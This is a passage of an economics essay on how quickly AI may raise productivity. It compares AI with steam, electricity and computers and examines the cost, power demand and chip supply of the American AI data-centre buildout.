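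In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), Baily, Byrne and two other economists from the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve Board say they think generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope. Their best evidence is how fast the technology is improving. They compare a $349 graphics chip from 2007 with a $299 one from 2024 that does about 50 times as many calculations per second. They also cite research showing that the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. Some industry claims look inflated beside their figures. They say Nvidia's Blackwell chips produce roughly four times as many tokens as the previous generation for similar power, whereas Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the gain in performance per watt at 35 times. Such comparisons depend heavily on the model and how fast it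 answers.

Baily and colleagues also list inventions that build on generative AI. These include ChatGPT, which let ordinary users talk to models that had previously required some programming or a specialist website, as well as coding assistants, software that connects AI models to robots, and AI agents that make medical appointments and submit insurance claims. This is good evidence that AI prompts further inventions, but most of these are products that a firm can buy and add to its existing routine. Baily and colleagues consider it an open question whether firms will reorganise as needed. They note that earlier kinds of AI spread mostly in firms that had been highly digital from the start and so had less to reorganise.

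Their evidence that AI is a method of invention is more mixed. Researchers at Anthropic matched millions of conversations with its Claude models to occupations, and found that scientists used Claude far more than their share of employment would suggest, almost as intensively as programmers. This shows that scientists find AI useful, but not how much more they discover with it. Since 2023, about 60 public companies a quarter have mentioned AI close to words such as "research" or "discover" in calls with investors. This is weaker evidence, because executives had strong reasons to mention AI to investors in 2023.

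The patent data are weaker still. The number of American patents related to AI rose by about 50 percent from 2018 and has stayed at that level since 2019. Baily and colleagues connect the rise to the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. But patents commonly take about two years to be granted, so many of those issued in 2018 must have been applied for before that paper appeared.

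Even if AI meets every criterion for a general-purpose technology, productivity growth might not rise above its recent rate. Earlier computing, including older kinds of machine learning, contributed to that rate. If that contribution is fading, generative AI has to make up for the decline before it can raise growth any higher.

### From a model to a reorganised business

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case that AI will follow the slow pattern of earlier technologies. By "normal", *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) doesn't mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. Their argument is that a better model affects the economy only after several further stages, and that each stage has its own speed limit. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, gives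 an example of each:

| Stage | Narayanan's example | What mainly limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Research and experiments |
| Products | A code editor with AI | Making the method reliable for a particular use |
| Early adoption | People creating simple apps with AI | Learning what the product is good for |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Changing organisations, rules and habits |

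The step from method to product can be slow because a model that does well in tests may fail in actual use. The essay's example is a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors had already noticed. Current models are far more capable, but a hospital still has to find mistakes like this before it can rely on them, and some mistakes appear only with real patients.

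Early adoption can be very fast, because people can use a chatbot the day it comes out, but organisations usually take much longer to adapt. An insurer that lets software settle claims has to decide who is responsible for wrong decisions, rewrite its contracts with repair shops, and reassign or dismiss its claims handlers. A model that scores better on tests does not make these changes much faster.

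Narayanan and Kapoor restated their argument in September 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They emphasise that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, which gives governments and firms many chances to influence the result. They think this would still be true even if AI began to improve itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the system.

They add that these limits should lie outside it, so their argument is partly a recommendation. A rule that a doctor must approve each diagnosis slows adoption only while it lasts. If a rival country dropped the rule and its patients did well, other governments would come under pressure to drop it too. The forecast of slow adoption therefore depends partly on governments and firms remaining cautious.

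### AI that could speed its own adoption

The history of earlier general-purpose technologies may be a poor guide to AGI, because none of them could develop its own complementary inputs, such as new work processes and trained staff. When factories adopted electric motors, people had to work out where to put the machines, train the staff and persuade the owner to pay for it all. AGI could do most of this kind of work itself. At an insurance company, for example, it could study how the company handles claims, write the new software, run the old and new systems side by side, and teach the staff.

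Sarma and colleagues attribute a version of this argument to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expects very capable systems to adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and overcome obstacles to their own deployment, while competition puts companies and countries that wait at a disadvantage. If he is right, today's productivity figures are very weak evidence about the economy after AGI, because they reflect AI that mostly can't do these things. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens makes a related objection to Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't show AI is continuous with past technologies.

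The objection weakens Helpman and Trajtenberg's model the most. In that model, output falls because people leave production to develop complementary inputs. If AI develops those inputs instead, people can stay in production, and the slump may be short or never happen. The firm in the J-curve example could keep all 100 workers in production and go straight from 100 units to 105. Its measured productivity would dip only by the cost of the AI services it bought. If AI became good enough to do this work, the absence of a dip could mean either that firms hadn't begun to reorganise or that AI was doing the work for them.

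Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's coordination problems would partly remain. If AI cut the insurer's share of the cost from $60 million to $1 million, the insurer would have little reason to wait for anyone else. But even if AI makes the experiment cheaper, the first hospital to find out which decisions it can safely leave to AI still takes the risk, and other hospitals can still copy it for free. An AI developer could gain more from what the first hospital learns, because it could sell a thousand other hospitals a system that had learned from the first, if the first hospital allowed it.

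Those who expect slow adoption reply that a lot of the delay isn't work at all. Sarma and colleagues list regulatory approval, legal liability, the need to build robots and factories, and opposition from workers and the public. A simple formula separates the two kinds of delay:

time to reorganise = work needed ÷ (people + AI workers doing it) + waiting time

The redesign in the J-curve example took 20 worker-years, so ten people finished it in two years. Suppose the firm also has to wait a year for a regulator to observe the new process in use, for a total of three years. AI that did the work of 90 more people would cut the total to about 1.2 years. AI that did the work of 990 more would cut it to just over one year, and no amount of AI could cut it below one year. If the wait were eight years, as it might be for a hospital that had to replace its buildings, the larger amount of AI would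 only cut the total from ten years to about eight.

This is the weak-link argument applied to time, and it also depends on which limits are treated as fixed. Some delays are the time it takes people to do the work. A regulator may take a year because it has 12 people reading applications, and AI could help them read faster. A medical trial that has to follow patients for five years is much harder to shorten, although better simulations might eventually make some trials unnecessary. Other delays come from people who don't want the change. A manager whose department would disappear may find reasons to postpone the redesign, even if AI could do it quickly.

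New firms that use AI from the start could avoid much of this because they have no old departments to reorganise. If they had 1 percent of a market and doubled their share every year, they would have half of it in less than six years, whatever the older firms did. Growth that fast is plausible in software or advertising. In banking or hospital care, a new firm also needs licences, money and customers who trust it, so it would probably grow more slowly.

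Each existing theory leaves out half of the problem. Helpman and Trajtenberg explain why complementary inputs take time, but in their model people have to develop them. Restrepo lets AI do any kind of work, including research, but firms in his model reorganise as soon as doing so is profitable. To settle the argument, a theory would have to let AI develop the complementary inputs, at a pace that depends on its abilities and on how much compute firms could spare for this. It would also have to treat waiting time separately, explain who has the power to shorten it, and allow new firms to replace old ones.

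Testing even a good theory would require data that hardly anyone collects. Researchers could record how long similar firms take to redesign the same process with successive generations of AI, and how much of that time is spent on work rather than waiting. Suppose insurers needed two years to rebuild a claims department with 2026 models and six months with 2028 models. Most of the delay would then have been work that AI could take over, and the history of earlier technologies would be a poor guide to how long the rest of the economy needs. If the time barely changed while the models became much better, Narayanan and Kapoor would have a much stronger case.

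## How long steam, electricity and computers took

Steam power took 80 to 100 years to have its largest effect on British productivity. Electricity took about 40 years to transform American factories, and computers took about 25 to speed up American productivity growth. Economists who expect AI to change the economy slowly usually have these three cases in mind. The lengths of the delays depend on the starting points, which here are James Watt's steam engine patent of 1769, the first commercial sale of electric power in 1882 and the first microprocessors of the early 1970s.

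### Steam power in Britain

Watt's engine is a symbol of the Industrial Revolution, but it did very little for productivity in Watt's lifetime. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated its effect with growth accounting, which splits economic growth into the parts that come from each input. One part of his calculation is

contribution to growth = engines' share of national income × growth of steam power per worker

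From 1800 to 1830, steam power per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year. But steam engines accounted for only 0.4 percent of national income, so this added about 0.02 percentage points to annual growth. From 1870 to 1910, steam power per worker grew at the same rate but added over five times as much to annual growth, because the engines' share of income had risen to 2.2 percent.

Crafts adds what users saved as steam power became cheaper, and makes a similar calculation for railways, whose trains ran on steam. These are his estimates of what each added to the growth of output per worker, in percentage points a year:

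| | Steam engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none yet | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | none yet | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The early figures are tiny because so few businesses used steam. In 1830 Britain still got as much power from water as from steam, and steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of its capital stock. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services used hardly any.

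Steam power was also expensive for a long time. A horsepower cost a Lancashire textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, but only £8 by 1870. Most of the fall came from high-pressure engines, which needed less than half as much coal as Watt's. Textile mills couldn't run them economically until better boilers arrived in the 1840s.

These estimates leave out indirect effects, such as factories moving closer together once they no longer needed a river. Crafts thinks such effects were negligible before 1850 and may have been much larger afterwards, which would make the delay look even longer. Steam was also only one of many inventions in the Industrial Revolution, and for decades it was a minor one. In a later article, *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2004) found that new technology as a whole fully explains why British labour productivity growth sped up.

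### The electric factory

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned metal shafts that ran along the ceiling of every floor. Leather belts carried power from the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath them. All the shafts turned from morning until night, even when only a few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) cites estimates that turning the shafts used between a third and three quarters of the engine's power.

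American manufacturers electrified in three steps. First they replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. In the 1890s some began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. In the last step, called unit drive, they put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts. A few manufacturers did this before 1900, but it became the usual method only after the First World War.

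Equipment makers first sold electric motors as a way to save coal, but power was usually no more than 3 percent of the cost of making a product. The larger gains came from reorganising the factory. When each machine had its own motor, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work and move them when the work changed. Cranes could travel where the shafts had been, and more light reached the floor. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power.

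In 1901 an engineering professor reported that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same machines, workers and floor space. His examples came from enthusiasts, so they may be better than typical.

Devine's figures show that electric motors provided less than 1 percent of the power that drove American factory machines in 1889, 5 percent in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. Electric light had reached only 3 percent of homes in 1899, Buteau writes in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, summarising a 1990 article by the economic historian Paul David.

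The factory figures count a motor that turned an old line of shafts the same as a motor built into a lathe. Nobody collected full figures on how many factories had reached unit drive, where each machine has its own motor. By 1919 more than half of factory power was electric, yet manufacturing productivity had barely grown in ten years. Surveys of whether firms use AI have the same weakness, because a firm can answer yes without having changed how it works.

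The gains finally came in the 1920s. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, report that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by 0.2 percent a year from 1909 to 1919 and by 5.3 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

David and Wright think electricity was only part of that cause. War and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages, relative to other prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher than ten years earlier. Employers had to get more out of each worker, and unit drive gave them a way to do it. The war may also have delayed investment in new factories, in which case part of the surge was catching up.

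Other economic historians give electricity even less credit. In *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2015) estimate that it accounted for 28 percent of manufacturing's productivity growth in the 1920s, including indirect effects. That would be 1.4 percentage points a year if total factor productivity grew by about 5 percent a year. They attribute the rest to many separate improvements. In a passage in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), the historian Richard Langlois suggests that America's willingness to let new firms destroy old ones mattered more than any particular technology. The technology think tank ITIF (2018) cites a similar estimate, that electricity and the internal combustion engine together provided 30 percent of American productivity growth from 1899 to 1941, but considers it too low because the historical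 data are limited.

Even on the lower estimates, electricity helped manufacturing a lot. But those estimates make the 1920s a less encouraging precedent for AI, because a similar surge might need several other things to go well at the same time.

### Whether AI faces the same delays

Much of the delay came from old factories that still worked. Suppose a steam-powered mill cost $10,000 a year to run, and an electric one would cost $7,000, plus $5,000 a year for the new building and machines. The owner would keep the old mill until it wore out. Someone who needed a new mill anyway would have to pay for a building either way, so they would choose electricity. New plants therefore tended to adopt unit drive first, and the investment boom of the 1920s helped it spread.

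This matters less for AI in office work, because an accounting firm doesn't have to demolish anything to start using it. Old record systems can still delay adoption, since a bank may hesitate to replace software that has run its accounts safely for 30 years. Warehouses and hospitals face a problem more like the mill owner's, because robots might need a different building.

The need for a new layout applies to AI much more directly. Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, compares lenders that use AI to check loan documents with a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the same floor layout (*The AI Moment*, 2026). The lenders save time and money, but their process is the same. The essayist Gwern makes a similar point about existing companies in general, which are organised around people.

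Factories also had to wait for suitable machines. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their models for unit drive, and machines designed around their own motors probably weren't common until after the First World War. AI agents have an advantage here because they can often operate software designed for people, though a robot has a harder time in an old factory.

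Most manufacturers didn't know how to plan an electric factory and needed engineers to show them. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free. AI companies can send engineers to their customers too, and AI may eventually do a lot of this work itself.

Factories waited a long time for cheap power from a grid. In 1909 nearly two thirds of their motor capacity still ran on electricity that manufacturers generated themselves. Utilities then built larger power stations and connected their networks. David and Wright date the real momentum in factory electrification to the years after 1914, when the price of power fell sharply relative to other prices. This cause of delay has almost disappeared for an ordinary firm adopting AI, which already has electricity and the internet and can rent a model the same day, at prices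 that have been falling much faster than electricity's did. A shortage of chips or power could still limit the total amount of AI that firms can use.

Schooling and wages also affected the speed of change. American employers wanted workers who could read, count and learn new routines, and high schools were producing many more of them. High wages gave employers a strong reason to reorganise. If AI kept wages down, firms that still relied on people would have less reason to redesign their work than manufacturers had in the 1920s.

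Countries that electrified later often did it faster. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its manufacturers used electric power about as widely as American ones. By 1930, electrification was more complete in Japan than in the United States. Much of the American delay therefore came from finding out what worked, which other countries could then copy. But although British manufacturers had copied the motors, their total factor productivity grew by only 1.9 percent a year from 1924 to 1937, far below the American rate in the 1920s.

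### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", a remark that became known as the Solow paradox. In *Computer and Dynamo*, Paul David used the history of electricity to help explain it. Computers provided 0.56 percent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, and less than 14 percent in 1990. By that measure, American businesses were about as computerised around 1990 as American factories were electrified at the start of the twentieth century.

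Firms also began with the uses that required the least reorganisation. David and Wright describe how firms often used personal computers as terminals for their old mainframes, or to produce smarter-looking documents and more reports for managers. Factories had similarly used their first electric motors to turn the old shafts.

Crafts has a different answer to Solow, which is that computers were already contributing a lot. He used estimates by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel to divide the growth of American output per hour into two parts, again in percentage points a year:

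| | 1974–1990 | 1991–1995 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making and using computers, software and telecoms equipment | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.79 |
| Everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Total | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

Even in the first period, computing provided half of all growth in output per hour, and more than steam did in any period. The way statisticians adjust prices for better computers explains part of the gap, but probably no more than 0.2 points. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts suggests that the real puzzle is why economists expected more from computers so soon.

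Computers added more to economic growth than steam did because their numbers and power grew faster. Income from computing equipment was only 3.3 percent of national income from 1974 to 1990, but the amount of computing equipment per hour of work grew by about 12 percent a year, more than twice as fast as steam power per worker grew in any period. AI is improving faster than computers did, so it could affect growth while it is still a small part of the economy.

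The table also shows that the whole acceleration of the late 1990s came from making computers and buying more of them, while the contribution of everything else fell slightly. This casts doubt on the usual explanation that firms had finally reorganised around computers. If reorganisation had made shops and banks much more productive, some of the gain should have appeared under everything else. Estimates for a slightly longer period allow for a larger effect from reorganisation. Bakker and colleagues report that total factor productivity outside computer production added 0.9 points a year from 1995 to 2004, although that figure includes every other kind of improvement.

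Daly remembers more reorganisation than this. She began her career at the San Francisco Fed in the 1990s, when its economists visited factories and found firms redesigning their production around computers. In 1996 the official productivity figures still showed little improvement. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, distrusted them because they didn't fit the surge of investment in information technology, and statisticians later revised them upwards. Deregulation, global trade and stable food and energy prices also helped the economy in those years, so the visits alone can't show how much computers contributed.

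Statistics can also miss improvements for customers. An airline's 24-hour telephone booking line is useful to travellers, but it doesn't raise the airline's measured output. The economist Brad DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, expects AI to make this problem worse. If Amazon pays for an AI model that lets customers shop by conversation but sells the same products, its measured productivity falls even though shopping has become easier.

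The acceleration ended around 2004, and growth in output per hour fell back to about 1.5 percent a year. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, Paul Krugman (2026) calls this early end disappointing and says it deserves as much attention as the slow start of electricity. An extra 0.9 percentage points a year for nine years leaves output per hour about 8 percent higher than it would have been. That gain was valuable, but it looks much more like a rise in the level of output than a permanent increase in its growth rate.

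### Railways, fibre-optic cables and what investors left behind

Infrastructure can spread much faster than the reorganisation that makes full use of it. Britain's first major railway, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. By the early 1850s Britain had about 7,000 miles of track, including the main routes, and by 1855 its railways were worth 30 percent of a year's GDP. A few companies with willing investors could build these lines before most of the traffic existed.

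Many of those investors lost money when railway shares collapsed after the mania of the 1840s, but the track remained. According to Crafts's figures, trains ran about 60 million miles a year in the early 1850s, 200 million by the mid-1870s and over 400 million by 1910. Much of the demand for railways came too late for the people who had paid for the first lines.

American telecommunications companies repeated the pattern in the late 1990s, when they laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone yet needed. WorldCom and Global Crossing, two of the largest, went bankrupt in 2002. Other companies bought cable cheaply, and internet services later used it to carry video and other data.

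An AI crash would probably leave less behind for each dollar spent than the railway and cable crashes did. Railway embankments and buried cables can last for decades, as can a data centre's building and grid connection. But much of the money for AI goes on chips, which can become obsolete within a few years as better ones appear. If demand for AI arrived ten years late, most of the chips would need replacing.

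Even a network that everyone uses may add less to output than its visible effects suggest. Railways changed where Americans farmed, what they could buy and how they set their clocks. In 1964 the economic historian Robert Fogel estimated what American railways had contributed by 1890. He worked out how much more it would have cost to send the same freight by canal, river and wagon. The extra cost came to less than 5 percent of national output, or not much more than a year's growth at the time.

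Fogel's estimate is low because canals were a fairly good alternative. The same reasoning applies to a law firm that hands all its contract reviews to AI. If people used to do the work for $10 million a year and AI does it equally well for $4 million, the gain is $6 million a year, no matter how much the office changes. A technology adds much more when it does something that had no good alternative, such as finding a drug that human researchers would have missed.

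A serious weakness of his method is that it assumes people would have sent much the same goods between the same places without railways. Some farms and factories existed only because of the railways, so the true figure could be higher, though it is hard to say by how much.

### How far these cases can guide a forecast

Three technologies are a very small sample, and the length of each delay depends on the starting date. Daly counts nearly 100 years for electricity because she starts with the scientific discoveries of the 1830s. She dates AI from the 1940s and 1950s, so it would already be well into its own delay. A 100-year delay starting in 1950 would put AI's main effect on productivity in 2050. If the delay instead started with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the effect would come in 2062 using electricity's 40 years, or in 2047 using computers' 25 years.

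The delays also seem to be getting shorter. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution*, notes that computers brought economic benefits much faster than steam did, and expects AI to be quicker than earlier technologies too, though perhaps without spectacular growth. If each delay were about half as long as the one before, AI's would end in the mid-2030s. That estimate is unreliable because it extrapolates from only three technologies, though assuming another 40-year delay means extrapolating from just one.

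Economists also chose these examples after they knew the outcome. In 1955 a forecaster might have included nuclear power, since many people expected it to provide cheap energy for almost everything. It became a useful source of electricity but transformed very little else. Because the list includes only successes, it can show how long they took but not how often promising technologies succeed.

Scholars disagree about whether "general-purpose technology" is a useful category. David and Wright note that some lists of these technologies have grown to include lasers, the internet and the factory system, and they worry that history is too short to have had so many revolutions. In 2008 the economic historian Alexander Field questioned whether economic history needs the category. Clifford Bekar, Kenneth Carlaw and Richard Lipsey defended it in 2018, arguing that it describes a kind of technology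 and doesn't require any particular pattern of productivity growth. If they are right, even convincing proof that AI is a general-purpose technology wouldn't be a reason to expect a productivity surge like the one in the 1920s.

Growth can also speed up without a technology of this kind. Krugman says radical new technologies didn't drive the boom after the Second World War. Bakker and colleagues put American total factor productivity growth at 1.3 percent a year from 1899 to 1941, when factories were electrifying, and at more than 2 percent a year from 1960 to 1973. Faster growth in the 2030s would therefore not by itself show that AI had caused it.

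Around 2000, David and Wright thought it was too early to be disappointed with computers, but they warned that the resemblance to electricity couldn't show whether a surge would come or how long it would take. That would depend on decisions that firms and governments had not yet made.

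## How far energy, chips and data centres have already been reorganised

The claim that companies are rebuilding energy supply, chip production and data centres for AI is the easiest part of the AGI economy to check, because researchers can count chips, add up electricity use and photograph cooling towers from space. Their figures show one of the largest construction booms in American history, but all data centres together still use less than 2 percent of the world's electricity.

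### What one campus costs

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, works out the cost of a typical American campus for training AI models. He is a professor at Columbia Business School and wrote the paper for a Brookings Institution conference in September 2026. His campus draws 200 megawatts. About a sixth of that goes on cooling and other overheads, which leaves 166.7 megawatts for the computers. These stand in racks, cabinets that each hold 72 of Nvidia's AI chips and draw about 142 kilowatts:

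166,700 kilowatts ÷ 142 kilowatts per rack ≈ 1,170 racks

That comes to about 84,000 chips. If they ran day and night, the campus would use as much electricity in a year as 170,000 American homes.

The campus costs about $8.2 billion. The data centre building and its equipment account for $2.2 billion, extra power infrastructure for $0.4 billion, and the computers and the network between them for $5.6 billion. The racks alone cost $4.7 billion, at about $4 million each.

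As at Huang's one-gigawatt site, power is a small part of the cost but delay is expensive. If the computers lose their value over five years, each year they stand idle costs the owner about $1.1 billion, nearly three times the price of the power infrastructure.

### From one campus to $10 trillion

Five such campuses would draw one gigawatt and cost $41 billion, including the computers. Huang's figure of about $40 billion over 15 years excludes computers, so it may include interest or running costs. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that companies will complete 183 gigawatts of data centres in the United States by 2032. At $41 billion per gigawatt, they would cost $7.5 trillion.

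His total for 2025 to 2032 is higher, at $10.3 trillion. He assumes the cost of a gigawatt rises by 4 percent a year and includes early spending on another 118 gigawatts that would open after 2032. The total averages about $1.3 trillion a year, or 3.6 percent of American GDP. The share would be smaller if AI made the economy grow much faster, but he still puts it at about 3 percent with real growth of 4 percent a year.

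Van Nieuwerburgh compared this with earlier American booms in a Brookings podcast, which 许 reports in *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%*:

| Boom | Average investment, percent of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| AI data centres, 2025–2032 (projected) | 3.6 |
| Railways, 1870–1890 | 2.2 |
| Highways, 1950s | 1.1 |
| Telecommunications and the internet | 1.1 |
| Canals | 0.7 |
| Electrification | 0.5 |

He told reporters that the AI buildout was "by far the largest" and 50 percent larger than the railway boom (Brown, 2026, *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*). But he said on the podcast that the older estimates don't all measure the same things, and that railway investment passed 4 percent of GDP in some years.

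The railway figure leaves out locomotives and carriages, while the AI figure includes computers, which are two thirds of the cost. Without computers, the AI buildout would average about 1.2 percent of GDP, close to the figure for highways and only a little over half the figure for railways. Chips have more in common with locomotives than with track, because they do the work and are the first part to need replacing.

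The historical figures also changed between drafts. In Van Nieuwerburgh's draft from March 2026, electrification averaged 1.1 percent of GDP and highways 1.6 percent, while the AI buildout came to 2.8 percent. AI was the largest boom in both drafts, so its rank is more reliable than the size of its lead over railways, which grew from about a sixth to about two thirds in six months.

### How much of it exists

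Most of the projected 183 gigawatts don't exist yet. In the March draft, the count started from projects that developers had announced or planned, using estimates from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory that combines commercial databases with maps of power lines and fibre-optic cables. These projects could add up to 200 gigawatts by 2032. At the time, the US had about 50 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds and another 36 under construction.

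A developer can announce a data centre campus without a tenant, a loan or a grid connection. The IET, an engineering institution, reports that 140 proposed British data centres could together need 50 gigawatts, 5 gigawatts more than the country's current peak demand. Britain is very unlikely to double its power supply for them, so many will probably never open.

Spending is better evidence than announcements. Five large technology companies' capital spending passed $400 billion in 2025 and was due to rise by 75 percent in 2026, according to *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. Van Nieuwerburgh expects more than $800 billion in 2026. These five companies now invest more than the whole world does in producing oil and natural gas. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment put the American companies'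 spending on computing clusters at about $670 billion, or 2 percent of American GDP, which already makes the buildout about as large, relative to the economy, as the average year of the railway boom.

To reach $10.3 trillion, spending would have to average about $1.5 trillion a year from 2027 to 2032, nearly double the 2026 level. The comparison is rough because the big companies also build abroad and other firms build in the United States. Goldman Sachs's baseline for AI infrastructure is $7.6 trillion from 2026 to 2031, a similar amount per year. The bank says the total could change depending on, among other things, the useful life of chips, the cost of data centres and how long physical bottlenecks last.

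### Electricity

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity worldwide in 2025, and the IEA expects them to use 950 by 2030, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. These figures cover all data centres, including those that store photographs and run websites. The IEA expects electricity demand from AI-focused data centres to triple.

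Data centres' electricity demand rose by 17 percent in 2025, while total electricity demand rose by 3 percent, according to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours that year, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so the total increase was roughly 830 terawatt-hours. Data centres accounted for only about 70 of those because they started from a small base.

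Data centres should remain a small part of the increase in global electricity demand. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports an IEA forecast that demand will grow by about 1,100 terawatt-hours a year until 2030. Data centres would account for about 93 of those, or 8 percent, and industry, electric vehicles, air conditioning and other uses for the rest. Even without AI, the world would need to build most of the power stations and lines it now plans to build.

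The IEA's projection for 2030 has hardly changed since April 2025, even though the big technology companies have greatly increased their spending. It was 945 terawatt-hours in the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* and is now 950. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* explains that bottlenecks throughout the supply chain have made faster growth in the near term less likely, despite booming investment and a surge in planned projects.

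The IEA's forecast is hard to reconcile with Van Nieuwerburgh's 183 new gigawatts in the United States by 2032. The extra 465 terawatt-hours a year that the IEA expects worldwide by 2030 would run about 53 gigawatts of data centres around the clock, or 88 gigawatts if they used only 60 percent of their capacity on average. Van Nieuwerburgh's figure for one country is more than twice as high, and two more years of growth would close only part of the gap. Either the IEA is much too cautious or a large part of the American pipeline will open late or never.

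### Getting power to the site

AI already strains the grid in some places, though national averages don't show it. Data centres account for just over 4 percent of electricity demand in the United States, about 2 percent in Europe and about 1.1 percent in China, according to slides from Columbia Business School. But they cluster where infrastructure is good, and a single large campus can need as much power as a city. Van Nieuwerburgh says grid capacity, transmission access and permits can take several years to secure.

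Part of the wait is avoidable, because a utility has to plan for the busiest hours of the year. Suppose a local grid can spare 200 megawatts except for about 100 hours a year, mostly on hot summer evenings. If the new campus needs full power from the grid at all times, it has to wait for another line or power station, but it could connect much sooner if its operator agreed to use its own generators or batteries during those hours.

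Utilities call this a flexible connection. Straus cites a study by the companies Camus and encoord and Princeton's ZERO Lab, which found that data centres could cut their wait by three to five years by combining flexible connections with their own generating capacity. The ordinary wait must therefore be at least that long.

On-site generation moves some of the problem from the grid to the factories that make generating equipment. A developer who installs gas turbines needs less from the utility, but has to compete with utilities and other developers for the turbines. OpenAI's request that the government give data centres priority access to turbines and transformers suggests that buyers can't always get them quickly, even when they have the money. The IEA thinks investment in making energy equipment and chips could allow faster growth after 2030.

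### Local and state resistance

Many people who live near planned data centres worry about their electricity bills. Consultants Long Lam and Natalie Northrup of the Brattle Group found that a large new customer can lower other customers' rates by up to 6 percent or raise them by up to 9 percent, according to *The truth about data centers and electricity prices* (Roberts, 2026).

A new data centre can lower or raise the average price of electricity, depending on how much it adds to the utility's costs. Suppose a utility has costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours at 10 cents each. A data centre then buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If serving it adds $140 million to the utility's costs, the average price falls to 9.5 cents, because the data centre helps pay for existing lines and power stations. If the utility has to build a lot and the extra cost is $300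 million, the average price rises to 10.8 cents.

Lam and Northrup say that regulators control most of the difference. Regulators can set a minimum bill, so that a data centre keeps paying for the equipment built for it even if it uses less power than its operator promised. They can also require data centres to supply their own power. Without such rules, households could have to pay for a substation whose only customer has left.

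ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) argues that electricity use is not a problem in itself, and that governments should act only when a data centre causes actual harm, such as higher household bills or a less reliable grid. ITIF wants federal agencies to develop measures of how much useful work data centres get from their power. Such measures could help a company compare two designs, but they wouldn't help a town decide whether to accept a campus, because a 200-megawatt campus takes 200 megawatts from the local grid however efficient it is.

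State governments have started to respond. New York issued an order on large data centres in July 2026. Van Nieuwerburgh said on the podcast that many states had attracted data centres with tax exemptions and cheaper electricity, but some had recently begun to withdraw these benefits. In Europe, public resistance and fragmented grids have slowed construction, according to Columbia Business School.

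This resistance can determine where companies build and delay projects by months or years. It is less likely to stop the national buildout while other places still want the investment. That would change if many states adopted strict rules at once, because few regions can supply as much power as a training campus needs.

### Chips and computing power

The research group Epoch AI measures AI computing power in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that was the industry standard in 2023. In January 2026, its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million H100s. The chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting the rest of the server and the cooling. The total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

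Sales of new computing power have been growing more slowly. Epoch AI finds that they have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. The total sold to date can't keep growing faster than annual sales for long. If companies sold 1 unit of computing power in the first year, 2.5 in the second, 6.25 in the third and 15.6 in the fourth, the total would grow 3.5-fold, then 2.8-fold, then 2.6-fold. Unless sales growth speeds up again, the total will soon be doubling every nine months too.

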